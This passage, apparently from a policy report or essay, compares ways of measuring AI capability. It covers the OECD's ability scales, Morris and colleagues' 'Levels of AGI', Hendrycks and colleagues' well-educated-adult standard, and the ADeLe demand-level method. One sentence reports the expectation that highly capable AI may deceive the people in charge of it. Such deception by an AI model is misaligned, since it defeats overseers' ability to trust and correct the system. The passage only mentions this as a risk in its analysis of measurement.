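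Dropping manipulation and robotic intelligence from the OECD's nine scales would not leave a purely mental benchmark. The social interaction scale counts having a body as one of its seven dimensions, and describing videos is a typical task at level 5 of the language scale. Since a system needs to meet only most aspects of a level to qualify, a machine without a body might still reach the top of the social scale, but the experts would have to decide how much its missing body mattered.

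### Other omissions

Of the omitted abilities, only consciousness has a draft scale. The abstract of the OECD's technical report gives no reason for leaving it out of the beta version. A summary on a European Union website for digital skills lists consciousness as one of ten OECD indicators, so readers may see the total given as nine or ten.

Consciousness is difficult to put on a scale like the others because they rate what a system can do, whereas the usual question about consciousness is whether the system experiences anything. A language model trained on human writing can describe a toothache convincingly whether or not it feels pain. Consciousness in people may go together with useful abilities, such as directing attention and noticing one's own mistakes, but Burnell and colleagues already measure those abilities under other headings. A test of general intelligence therefore loses little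 by leaving consciousness out, although no one could tell from a perfect profile whether the machine could suffer.

The published scales don't entirely avoid qualities that are hard to verify from performance. At level 5 for creativity, the OECD expects "intentionality, authenticity and full agency", and one of its example tasks is writing an acclaimed autobiographical bestseller. Critics could judge the book without knowing whether its author had any life experience to draw on.

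None of the frameworks has a scale for how long a system can work without help. They treat long-running work as the result of other abilities. Burnell and colleagues, for example, expect a system that cannot plan to have trouble with long tasks. The OECD's robotic intelligence scale mentions long and complex objectives at level 4, but there is no equivalent measure for an AI system that spends a week preparing a company's accounts.

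This is a serious gap because small errors accumulate. If a system has a 99% chance of getting each step of a task right, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A system that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better. Still, ratings based on short tasks could make a system look ready for a month's work when it would go wrong within the first day.

The frameworks treat values and ethical judgement less consistently. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from its "propensities", or what it tends to do, such as take risks or act in line with human values. They consider propensities essential for decisions about using a system but leave them out of the profile. This makes sense in a test of intelligence, because a dishonest person can still be intelligent. Their framework counts skill at deception towards social cognition, although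 they note that it could be harmful.

The OECD's scales cover both what a system can do and how it tends to behave. The problem-solving scale includes ethical reasoning, an ability, from level 3 upwards. But at level 5 of the robotic intelligence scale, a robot should also refuse tasks that conflict with the law or morality. An equally skilled robot that obeyed every order would not fully meet that description, even though it might be able to tell right from wrong. A buyer would want to know about its obedience, but a separate rating would make the difference between ability and behaviour clearer.

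Cost and energy have no scale either. There is a good reason to leave cost out of a definition of intelligence, since cheaper chips can lower the price of running a system without changing what it can do. But a government trying to work out whether AI will replace translators needs to know whether a machine translation costs five cents or five hundred dollars a page. The OECD accepts this limitation. Its indicators show where AI could technically do the work, and it leaves economic barriers to further analysis. Energy use also affects how many copies of a system anyone can run, which could matter more to a country's economy than whether a single copy reaches level 5.

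The last major omission is collaboration among AI agents. The OECD lists multi-agent systems as something a later version should account for. Human ability tests usually assess one person at a time, and frameworks based on human abilities have kept this approach. But much of what people achieve depends on teams, and a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system that divide up a job and check one another's work.

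Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including any built-in tools or modules, and note that some systems can call on other AI systems. This is sensible for a buyer, who gets the whole system, but it also lets a developer connect a language model, a planning program and a robot controller and present them as one system with a high rating on every scale. If the combination works reliably, there is no obvious reason to deny it the rating, since the human brain also has specialised parts. A thousand agents working together are harder to compare with a single adult. A company of a thousand people might be a fairer comparison, but none of the three frameworks includes results for one.

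## How levels are defined and which humans they refer to

After choosing which abilities to include, a framework's designers have to decide how good a machine must be at each one. The OECD describes what AI can do at each level. In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues rank a system against people who have the relevant skill. Hendrycks and colleagues check whether a system meets a single standard, the well-educated adult. The same machine can reach human level under one of these definitions but not another.

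### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues distinguish narrow systems, which do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The table gives their levels, with their examples from 2023. A percentile is the share of a group that someone outperforms, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than nine in ten people in that group.

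| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
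| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generator Dall-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein shapes), AlphaZero, Stockfish (chess) | Not yet achieved |

A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues thought chatbots were Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots as Emerging AGI. In a September 2025 revision, they renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings, which therefore don't cover current models.

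Researchers can also use the levels to compare rival definitions of AGI. According to Morris and colleagues, people who said that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI had something like Emerging AGI in mind. Legg's definition, a machine that can do what people typically can, is closest to Competent AGI. OpenAI's, a machine that outperforms people at most valuable work, is closest to Exceptional AGI. Two experts could therefore agree on what a system can do but set the threshold for AGI three levels apart.

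To apply the levels to a general system, an assessor needs a set of tasks, and nobody has drawn one up. Morris and colleagues think it is impossible to list everything a general system could do, so they propose a test that people would keep adding tasks to. They do not specify what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent even though they fail at some things. But they also write that an assessor can rule out a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. It is unclear how they would rate a system that passed 97% of the tasks but could not count the chairs in a photograph.

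For levels 2 to 4, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. In a test of English writing, for example, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This prevents a system from getting a high rating just because most people have never learned the skill. However, the rating still depends on who counts as skilled. A chess program that beats most people who know the rules might lose to most tournament players.

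The comparison group also changes from task to task. If the test includes specialist work, a general system would be compared with accountants on tax returns and with radiologists on X-rays. Competent AGI would then have to match the median practitioner in many professions, which no individual could do.

Morris and colleagues don't always use their own comparison group. They rate Dall-E 2 as Expert, which should mean it is better than 90% of adults who can draw. But they justify the rating by saying that its pictures are of higher quality than most people could draw, and most people draw badly. Dall-E 2 might have received a lower rating if it had been compared with illustrators.

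### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues give each system a total score rather than sorting systems into levels, and they require 100% for AGI. A lower total is the share of the test that a system has passed and does not correspond to any kind of person. GPT-5's 57%, for example, does not mean that it outperformed 57% of people.

The standard consists of abilities that well-educated people often have. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject a "superhuman aggregate" of what such people collectively know, but their general-knowledge questions come close to one. These questions cover physics, chemistry, biology, psychology, economics, geography, government and several kinds of history. A system may have to give the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and discuss contrapposto, a pose with the weight on one leg, in ancient sculpture.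 Many well-educated adults could answer one of these, but few could answer all three.

Suppose that, for each of eight subjects, 60% of well-educated adults know enough to pass, and that knowing one subject is unrelated to knowing another. The share who would pass all eight is 0.6^8, or about 1.7%. In reality, people who know a lot about one subject tend to know more about others, so the share would be higher, but most well-educated adults could still fall short of the standard named after them.

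*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates this definition highly for the precision of its human reference group, partly because human tests have population norms. "Well-educated" is more precise than "human", though it may mean a school-leaver to one assessor and a graduate to another. The paper also notes that the definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. A well-educated adult can also notice that a job needs doing and start on it unasked.

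### "100% of humans" and "all aspects"

The OECD objects that "outperforms 100% of humans" is hard to measure. This matters little in chess, because there are world rankings and a program can play the best person alive. But nobody knows who is best in the world at comforting a bereaved friend, so an assessor would have to test a sample of people.

Suppose a system outperforms all 1,000 people in a random sample. If a share *p* of the population is better than the system, the chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%, and it shrinks as *p* grows. The assessor can therefore be fairly confident that no more than 0.3% of people are better than the system. In a country with 50 million adults, as many as 150,000 could still be better than it.

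The objection is sound, but it applies only to the highest grade, which for a general system means superintelligence. The OECD's benchmark is for human-level intelligence, and its nearest equivalent in "Levels of AGI" is Competent AGI. An assessor needs far fewer people to estimate a group's median than to find its best member. The OECD also describes the highest grade as outperforming everyone "across all tasks", whereas Morris and colleagues require a given level of performance only on most tasks.

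A similar objection applies to the words "all aspects" in the OECD's definition of level 5. Nobody has a complete list of the aspects of language or creativity. For vision, the OECD's experts identified 32 component capabilities, such as locating objects and analysing motion, but level 5 also covers every change of lighting, angle and appearance that a person might encounter. No number of successes can prove that a system handles all aspects of an ability, because a critic can always come up with another case, such as a dented teapot seen in a steamy mirror, and one failure would disprove the claim.

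The OECD's definition is in one respect harder to test than a percentile. For a percentile, an assessor can draw people at random from a population and calculate the margin of error. There is no equivalent population of aspects, so an assessor who has checked 50 of them cannot calculate how many remain or how likely the system is to fail on them.

### Most aspects or all of them

The OECD's rating rule requires a system to meet only most aspects of a level, but in its methodology chapter the OECD writes that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects of the capability" up to that level.

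In practice, the experts seem to have required only most aspects of a level. They put LLMs at level 3 for language despite their weak analytical reasoning, and the OECD ranked the other kinds of language system lower still. These ratings don't fit a reading in which "all aspects" describes AI as a whole, with one system making up for what another lacks, and "most aspects" describes a single system. That reading would otherwise be plausible, since the OECD adds that any specific system may lack some aspects because of its design, as the scales reflect the general state of the art.

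The looser rule is also more realistic, because a system that is excellent in almost every respect shouldn't lose a level over one small flaw. But the rule doesn't define "most," which could mean six aspects out of ten or nine. It also treats important and trivial aspects alike, even though a language system that sometimes leaves out the word "not" could cause a law firm serious harm, while one that misses puns would still be useful.

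The creativity scale illustrates another difficulty with "all aspects". If a level includes everything below it, a system at level 3 should also manage levels 1 and 2. The OECD's example of level 3 is AlphaZero, which plays board games. AlphaZero can't adapt a recipe, an example task at level 1, or paint a head of state in the style of the Dutch masters, an example task at level 2. These tasks are only illustrations, so the rating may be justified, but it doesn't imply that AlphaZero can do the easier things on the scale.

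### Which people the OECD's level 5 refers to

The OECD mixes average and expert standards, so the scales differ greatly at level 5. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of which people have the abilities described.

| Scale | Part of the description or an example task at level 5 | People who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Learning any language on the fly from a small amount of data | Probably nobody |
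| Social interaction | Unlimited social memory; instant solutions in the most complex situations | Nobody |
| Problem solving | Complex problems across science, law, education and medicine | A team of experts |
| Creativity | Work on a par with world-class creators | A tiny minority |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Finding a vaguely described file and emailing it to a colleague | Most office workers |
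| Knowledge, learning and memory | Scientific research, policy decisions and legal argument | Professionals, each in their own field |
| Vision | The same performance as human vision | Most people with good eyesight |
| Manipulation | The precision and efficiency of a skilled human | People with practice at the task |
| Robotic intelligence | Helping people with disabilities at home; driving in varied conditions | Many adults |

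The OECD's creativity scale compares AI systems with different groups of people at different levels. A system at level 4 matches the creativity of the general population, and one at level 5 matches the best creators in the world. Someone who can write a warm and funny wedding speech but has never had an original idea about fashion or technology would therefore be at level 4.

The metacognition scale has no human reference group because its levels describe how much a task demands, without mentioning people or AI. An ordinary person may do well on it and badly on the creativity scale. No one would reach level 5 on all nine scales, so a machine that matched an average adult in every way would fail the OECD's benchmark for human-level general intelligence if the benchmark were taken literally.

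The OECD plans to make the human baselines more consistent in a later version, or to vary them on purpose. Varying them makes sense on scales meant for studying jobs, because a warehouse robot needs to see as well as an ordinary worker, while a fashion designer needs more than average creativity. A single comparison group would be better for judging general intelligence, because readers would then know which people the machine had matched.

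The result also depends on which tools people have during the comparison. A program that outperforms an accountant with a pencil may do worse than an accountant with a spreadsheet. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would prefer to compare it with a person driving with modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

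### Hallucination at different levels

The OECD's experts also disagreed about how hard it will be to stop AI from hallucinating. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, systems overcome the problem at level 5. On the metacognition scale, systems critically evaluate their own knowledge at level 3. On the language scale, critical thinking appears at level 5, yet the experts counted hallucination against LLMs when deciding between levels 2 and 3.

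Suppose a developer stopped a 2024 language model from hallucinating without otherwise improving it. This would remove one of the main obstacles to level 3 on the metacognition scale. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, the model would meet part of the description of level 5, but it would probably stay at level 3 because it still couldn't learn step by step from contact with the world. A minister who looked only at the second scale would see no progress, although the model had become far more useful to a hospital or a court.

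The OECD attributes the different placements to "different perspectives" on how difficult the problem is. They might also make sense if the scales referred to different skills, since a student can learn to recognise when she is unsure of an answer long before she stops making mistakes, but the OECD does not give this explanation. Unless the OECD harmonises the placements, a level 3 on one scale may represent a harder achievement than a level 4 on another.

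Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem because they do not rank abilities by how difficult they are for machines. They test for hallucination as part of memory retrieval, and a system that stops hallucinating earns the marks for that regardless of its other abilities.

### One system under each definition

The same AI system can get very different ratings in different frameworks. Morris and colleagues put AlphaZero at level 5 because it plays better than anyone alive, while the OECD put it at only level 3 for creativity.

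An invented example shows how much a system's level depends on the definition, even when everyone agrees about the facts. A hospital's program for interpreting between Spanish and English outperforms 60% of adults who speak both languages well. On an OECD-style scale for interpreting, it fully meets the description of level 4. Its assessors have divided the top level into ten aspects, and the program has eight of them, but it misses jokes and can't pick up an unfamiliar dialect from a few examples.

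| Definition of human level | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Level 2, Competent | Pass |
| At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Level 2, below Expert | Fail |
| Most aspects of the ability | Level 5 | Pass |
| All aspects of the ability | Level 4 | Fail |
| Everything that well-educated bilingual adults can usually do | Misses jokes | Fail |

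Anyone who did not know the definitions would misread the numbers, since level 2 is a pass in the first row and level 4 is a fail in the fourth. Even with a pass, the program would be only a Competent narrow system, because it does one kind of work.

The verdict also changes with the comparison group. Suppose that one adult in ten speaks both languages well and the other nine cannot interpret at all. The program outperforms all of those nine and 60% of the bilingual speakers, so the share of all adults that it outperforms is

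0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

If Morris and colleagues compared systems with all adults, the interpreting program would rate as Expert because it outperforms 96% of them. If they compared it only with professional hospital interpreters, it might outperform just 20% and fall short of Competent. The comparison with professionals is the most useful one for the hospital if it could otherwise hire them, but the program may already be good enough if a patient's ten-year-old son would otherwise interpret.

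### Why equal numbers need not mean equal steps

The levels of the OECD's scales are ordinal, so one step may be far harder than another. If AI took two years to move from level 2 to level 3, an official could not assume that it would reach level 4 two years later.

The OECD's measure of how exposed occupations are to AI includes an "AI Capability Gap index", which shows how far AI is from the capabilities an occupation requires. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative work has the lowest total gap across the nine scales. Suppose one job requires level 4 for language and AI is at level 3, while another requires level 3 for manipulation and AI is at level 2. Both gaps are one level, but developers might close one in a year and the other in ten.

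An official can tell whether there is a gap without knowing the size of the steps, because AI that is at or above the required level on every scale meets the requirements however far apart the levels are. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the gap has "effectively closed" for office and administrative support workers. If the ratings behind it are right, that finding depends much less on the size of the steps than a comparison between two jobs with large gaps would. It does not show that the workers will lose their jobs, and Digital Watch notes that the OECD does not intend the measure to predict job losses.

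Percentiles show only an order, as described levels do, although they look more exact. Suppose test scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The 50th percentile is at 100, the 90th at about 119 and the 99th at about 135. A system must then gain about 19 points to move from Competent to Expert and about 16 more to become Exceptional, although the first move covers 40 percentiles and the second only nine.

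When people have very similar scores, a small improvement can raise a program's percentile a lot. If nearly all proofreaders catch between 90% and 94% of errors, a program that improves from 89% to 95% goes from worse than almost all of them to better than almost all, though its users might hardly notice. On a task where people differ widely, such as mental arithmetic, a program could improve enormously and gain only a few percentiles.

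### What a scale that ends at human level leaves out

A system that only just reached level 5 on an OECD scale would get the same rating as a much stronger one. The score of Hendrycks and colleagues has the same limit, since it stops at 100%.

The OECD compares superhuman AI with microscopes, calculators and power tools, which have long let people do things they couldn't do unaided. But it says AI raises new questions where the advantage comes from intelligent behaviour.

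It is not always clear whether a system is quantitatively superhuman, meaning it does human tasks faster or more accurately, or qualitatively superhuman, meaning it does what people can't. A program that looks for patterns in ten million patient files is doing what a doctor does, only faster, so by the OECD's definition its reading is quantitatively superhuman. But if it finds a rare side effect that no doctor could discover in a lifetime of reading, the discovery looks more qualitatively superhuman.

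Morris and colleagues include both kinds in their Superhuman level. A system can reach it by beating everyone at a human task, and a general system at that level might also do things people can't do at all, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. Their scale therefore extends further than the OECD's, but it has a ceiling too, because a system slightly better than the best human and one a million times better would both be at level 5.

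A scale that stops at ordinary human performance may leave out the levels that matter most to a government concerned about risk. Morris and colleagues expect many of the most extreme dangers, including AI that deceives the people in charge of it, to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. They associate large-scale job losses with Expert AGI. All three levels are above the middle of the skilled population. On a scale such as vision, where level 5 means ordinary human performance, an AI's rating would stop changing before it reached them.

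## How a system is given a level

The OECD has experts study the available evidence and choose a system's level. Zhou and colleagues, who created ADeLe, instead rate the demands of each of several thousand questions, then calculate a system's levels from its answers.

### Expert judgement

The OECD would ideally base every scale on formal tests that both people and AI systems have taken. Such tests don't exist for many abilities, so its experts use whatever evidence is available, including benchmark results, competitions and studies of individual systems. They judge how relevant each result is and what it means, and they fill the remaining gaps from their own knowledge of the field. The OECD's methodology chapter gives no formula for these judgments, such as a fixed weight for each kind of evidence.

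Two careful experts could give the same system different levels because they chose different evidence or weighed it differently. Suppose a panel is rating household robots. A benchmark in which each robot picks up 500 objects gives success rates that the panel can compare, but perhaps only for objects lying apart on a clean table. In a competition, the organisers choose the kitchen, so the robots' makers can't prepare for the exact conditions, but each robot may get only two attempts. A close study of one robot may explain why it drops wet glasses without showing whether other robots drop them too.

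Some scales also have far more evidence than others. For language, there are thousands of tests. Researchers usually divide the field into roughly 40 types of task, such as translation and question answering. The OECD's experts sampled half of these types and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. For problem solving, they identified five to ten AI benchmarks for each level. They found few benchmarks for social interaction, so they compared individual well-known systems with the scale's seven dimensions. Existing measures of creativity mostly concern how effective and varied a system's output is, which matters only at the lower levels.

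Researchers often make a language benchmark harder once systems do well on it, and the OECD notes that the benchmark may then correspond to a different level. A translation system's score could drop from 90% to 60% because the new sentences are harder, and an expert who didn't know about the change might think the system had become worse.

### Why the top levels have the fewest tests

The middle levels of the OECD's scales often have standard benchmarks. At the higher levels, the experts gave estimates even where they had no solid measurements.

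Researchers usually build tests to compare existing systems. If every system scores zero, the test can't show which one is better, so there is little reason to pay people to write it. Behaviour at the higher levels is also expensive to test. A computer can mark 10,000 grammar exercises overnight, but level 5 for social interaction requires a machine to fit into any social setting. To check that, testers would have to place it among many groups of people for weeks and agree on what counts as fitting in.

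The lack of tests does limited harm while AI is at level 2 or 3. But the OECD's benchmark for general intelligence depends entirely on level 5, so the experts would have the least evidence for their most important decision. The OECD planned a workshop in 2026 to identify levels that need new tests or competitions, and expects to begin developing tests in 2027.

### How reliable the experts are

A rating method is reliable if different experts who see the same evidence choose the same level. The usual check is to have experts rate separately and compare their ratings. The OECD explains its rating for language but gives no figure for how closely the experts agreed. If four of seven experts choose level 3 and the others choose level 2, the published 3 looks the same as one that all seven support. An official deciding whether to replace court interpreters with AI would want to know about the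 split.

Experts could easily reach different ratings from the OECD's own account of creativity. It describes novelty (level 2) and surprise (level 3) as "apparent in recent foundational models", a group that normally includes LLMs, but then says that LLMs struggle to produce surprising outputs. A reader could rate LLMs at level 3 based on the first statement or level 2 based on the second.

Before the OECD had capability scales, it asked experts whether AI could pass its tests of adult literacy and numeracy. This is easier in one respect than choosing a level on a scale, because an expert can consider whether a known system could answer a particular question, such as one about the dosage on a medicine label. An expert choosing a level must also decide which tasks the level's description covers and how much each one matters.

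The OECD plans to survey a panel of experts every month about what AI can do, on the model of the University of Chicago's panel of economists. The survey would cover abilities that public benchmarks don't assess. If the OECD published the full range of answers, readers could see where the experts agree and where they disagree.

### How ADeLe rates questions

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The remaining two record how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer, since both can make a question harder without requiring more skill. For example, a person is more likely to make a mistake in ten simple sums than in one, even though the sums are no harder.

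Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each question's answer is to guess. A four-option multiple-choice question gets 75%, because a random guess is wrong three times out of four.

Each scale has a rubric, a written guide to its levels. The levels run from 0, for a question that doesn't require the ability, to 5+, and each comes with three example questions. A question's level on a scale is its demand level. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved without her knowing may have a demand level of 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with numbers.

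Zhou and colleagues wanted a given level to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, they assume that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. If the rule held, each step up would make success ten times rarer, so ADeLe's steps would have a known size, unlike the OECD's. Zhou and colleagues even treat a question at level 4 as twice as demanding as one at level 2.

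However, the scales have not yet been calibrated against people's results, and the marble puzzle doesn't fit the rule. Psychologists use it with young children, most of whom can solve it by about age five. If it belongs at level 4, then level 4 can't mean that only one person in 1,000 would succeed. Until someone tests the questions on a large sample of people, a demand level is better read as a match with the rubric's description than as a measure of how few people would succeed.

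OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that speed, they would need about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate everything once.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues had three people rate 50 questions for each scale. The raters discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more. The researchers measured agreement with an index on which 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected from random ratings, and anything above 0.7 is generally considered good. Agreement among the three people averaged 0.83 before their discussions, and agreement between GPT-4o and the ratings they settled on averaged 0.86.

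GPT-4o therefore applied the rubrics much as the people did. But all five raters were authors of the study, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would interpret the rubrics the same way.

### From answers to an ability level

Zhou and colleagues work out a system's level on each scale as follows:

1. Give the system all the questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Select the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured.
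3. Calculate the system's success rate at each demand level.
4. Fit a smooth, falling curve to those rates.
5. Find the demand level at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the system's ability on the scale.

The selection in step 2 prevents a weakness in one ability from lowering the result for another. If a question needs only basic physics but very advanced mathematics, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the system's knowledge of physics.

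The curve has the form

P(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

where P is the chance of success, *d* is the demand level, *a* is the system's ability and *k* is how steeply the curve falls. When the demand equals the ability, the chance of success is one half.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions at level 2 and 40% of those at level 4. The calculation uses the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), because it falls in a straight line as demand rises. It is 2.20 at level 2 and −0.41 at level 4, a fall of about 2.60 over two levels, so *k* is 1.30. The line reaches zero, where the odds are even, at 2 + 2.20 / 1.30, or about 3.7. That is the model's ability. The same curve gives its chances at the other levels:

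| Demand level | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 15% |

On a test with 100 questions from each of these levels, the model would score 54%. If the test had 700 questions at level 2 instead of 100, the model would score about 76%. Its ability would still be 3.7, because its success rate at each level would be the same.

Zhou and colleagues give a similar case with real data. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, answered 62% of the selected natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would have lowered its score to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

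A system with an ability of 3.7 can still be unreliable at level 3. The model in the example fails 29% of the questions at that level, and it has at least a 95% chance of success only when the demand is about 1.4 or lower. The OECD requires AI at a given level to show the capability "in a robust and reliable way", so a system with an ability of 4 on an ADeLe scale could fall well short of the OECD's standard for a level 4 of similar difficulty.

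ADeLe's ability estimates are also less certain at the top of its scales. The strongest models still answer many level 5 questions correctly, so their curves may not fall to 50% until beyond level 5, where there are no questions. To make the curves fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half the total weight. An ability score of 6 would therefore depend partly on that assumption. They acknowledge that ADeLe has very few good questions at level 5 or above and that its scales will have to be extended.

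### Predicting success on new questions

An accurate set of levels should help predict which new questions a system will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each model, they trained a small program to estimate the chance of a correct answer, based on the question's 18 demand levels and how hard its answer was to guess.

The researchers measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would do this half the time. The program did so about 84% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for tasks it had not seen before and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A language model that the researchers trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 79% on new ones. It also needed about 300 hours on a specialised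 chip for each model being assessed, whereas the small program needed about four seconds on an ordinary processor.

These results show that the demand levels contain useful information about difficulty, but for an entirely new benchmark the program still puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. In Zhou and colleagues' earlier version of the study, accuracy on new benchmarks dropped most for reasoning models, partly because the test had too few questions hard enough for them. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method may be less accurate for today's systems than the averages suggest.

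Good predictions also do not prove that each scale measures the ability it is named after. Questions rated high for learning and abstraction tend to be rated high for metacognition and logical reasoning too, so a model could fail them because it lacks any of the three. In the 2025 version of their study, Zhou and colleagues reported that six of the 18 scales could predict success about as well as the full set. If so, the predictions do little to show that the other 12 measure distinct abilities. In the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, however, they wrote that no subset predicted success nearly as well.

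### Newer versions of ADeLe

The published test is still version 1.0. In a 2026 note on the method, the ADeLe Team point out that developers have released much more powerful models since that version, and invite other researchers to help build new versions of the test. Zhou and colleagues have made a shorter test, ADeLe-Light, which leaves out many questions with similar demands and gives nearly the same profiles.

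*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), by other researchers, uses the rubrics in a study of propensities, or what AI systems tend to do. A language model again rated the questions. The demand scales are reusable because they describe questions and do not depend on any particular set of AI systems.

### Comparing the two methods

The ADeLe Team criticise the OECD for having experts assign levels rather than deriving them from experimental results. This is partly unfair, because the OECD's experts did look at test results, but the OECD has no fixed procedure for turning those results into a level. The team accept that the OECD's approach is simpler and can give policy makers a complementary account of AI. Patrick Kyllonen, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, also helped write both the OECD's problem-solving scale and ADeLe.

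ADeLe is much easier to reproduce than the OECD's exercise. Its questions, code and individual results are public, so other researchers could repeat the calculation and find exactly where their results differed. If a second panel repeated the OECD's exercise and chose a different level, it would be hard to tell whether the difference came from the evidence, the panel's reading of the level description or its standards.

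The OECD's scales cover far more of what people do than ADeLe's. ADeLe's questions are all text, and it has no scales for vision, handling objects or robotics. It has a scale for understanding other minds, but the curve for that scale uses only about 300 questions, compared with 3,785 for the natural sciences, and only 13 of them are in the hardest group. Zhou and colleagues also left out tasks with several valid answers or long written ones, to make marking dependable. That excludes much of what makes social life difficult, such as apologising to a neighbour, which can be done well in many ways.

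ADeLe's greatest weakness compared with a human panel may be its dependence on language models. GPT-4o rated the demands, helped to remove poor questions and was one of the two models that marked the answers. It was also one of the 15 models under test. Its results were the easiest to predict, which could mean that its ratings reflected which questions were difficult for it. But the two prediction methods that didn't use its ratings also did best on GPT-4o, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that Zhou and colleagues removed about 12% of the questions because the two markers didn't clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. Its results on the remaining questions may therefore have been unusually clear.

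Strong models perform similarly as raters. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, averaged 0.83 for agreement with the human raters, compared with GPT-4o's 0.86. A much smaller Llama model averaged only 0.74, and its ratings predicted success less well. This could be a problem for future versions, because a model may need to understand problems it can't solve in order to rate questions at level 6 or 7. People would have the same trouble checking its ratings, and some of the human raters already lacked the knowledge to judge the most specialised questions.

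The OECD could combine the methods. Its experts could use demand levels to decide how much a high score on a language or reasoning test shows, and save their own judgement for abilities that written questions can't test.

### How current the OECD's ratings are

The OECD planned to update its ratings for the first time at the beginning of 2026 and to maintain a repository of performance measures so that they keep up with AI. Early that year, its team set out two priorities in *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on the European Union website Futurium: keeping the indicators up to date with public evidence, and linking AI capabilities to tasks and skills at work. The team invited outside researchers to send benchmarks, evaluations and research reviews.

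Progress on the second priority has been more visible, with the OECD publishing its measure of how exposed occupations are to AI in May 2026. By mid-2026, the OECD's project page featured that measure but included no new ratings or results from the monthly expert survey, which the OECD had also planned to launch that year. The November 2024 ratings therefore appear to be the latest available.

The exposure measure could be misleading if it relies on old ratings. The OECD describes it as a comparison with "current AI capabilities", but the summary gives no date for the ratings. If they are from 2024, the measure may still show a gap for some jobs where newer systems have closed it. A training college that relied on the measure could spend two years preparing students for work that software can already do.

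### Two judgements in doubt

The ADeLe study, published in *Nature* in 2026, gives reason to question two of the OECD's judgements about what AI could do. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so they are close in age to the systems the OECD rated.

In problem solving, the OECD's experts put the kinds of problems that LLMs could handle at about level 1, whereas level 3 includes word problems in mathematics, science, medicine or engineering.

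Zhou and colleagues report that a small DeepSeek model solved 90.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They also tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered 84% of the questions correctly on a test of scientific problem solving and 88% on one of medical calculations. The OECD settled its ratings six months after the date of that version. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs were at level 1 in the kinds of problems they could solve.

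They don't establish level 3, however. GSM8K has been public for years, so models may have seen some of its problems during training. Zhou and colleagues also found that the medical test mainly measures whether a model can pick out the right details from a patient's notes, which isn't the skill its name suggests. None of the three tests measures reasoning about ethics or other people's intentions, which level 3 also includes. A fairer check would use newly written problems from all the areas in the description and vary their wording, to see whether a system that solves a problem about trains can still solve it when the trains are changed to buses.

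The other judgement concerns social interaction. The OECD includes inferring people's intentions in level 3, and its experts wrote that AI can't do this because it "lacks theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want. In ADeLe, reasoning models did clearly better than other models on questions about other minds, and some still had some success on the most demanding ones. Even a fairly small DeepSeek model showed the improvement.

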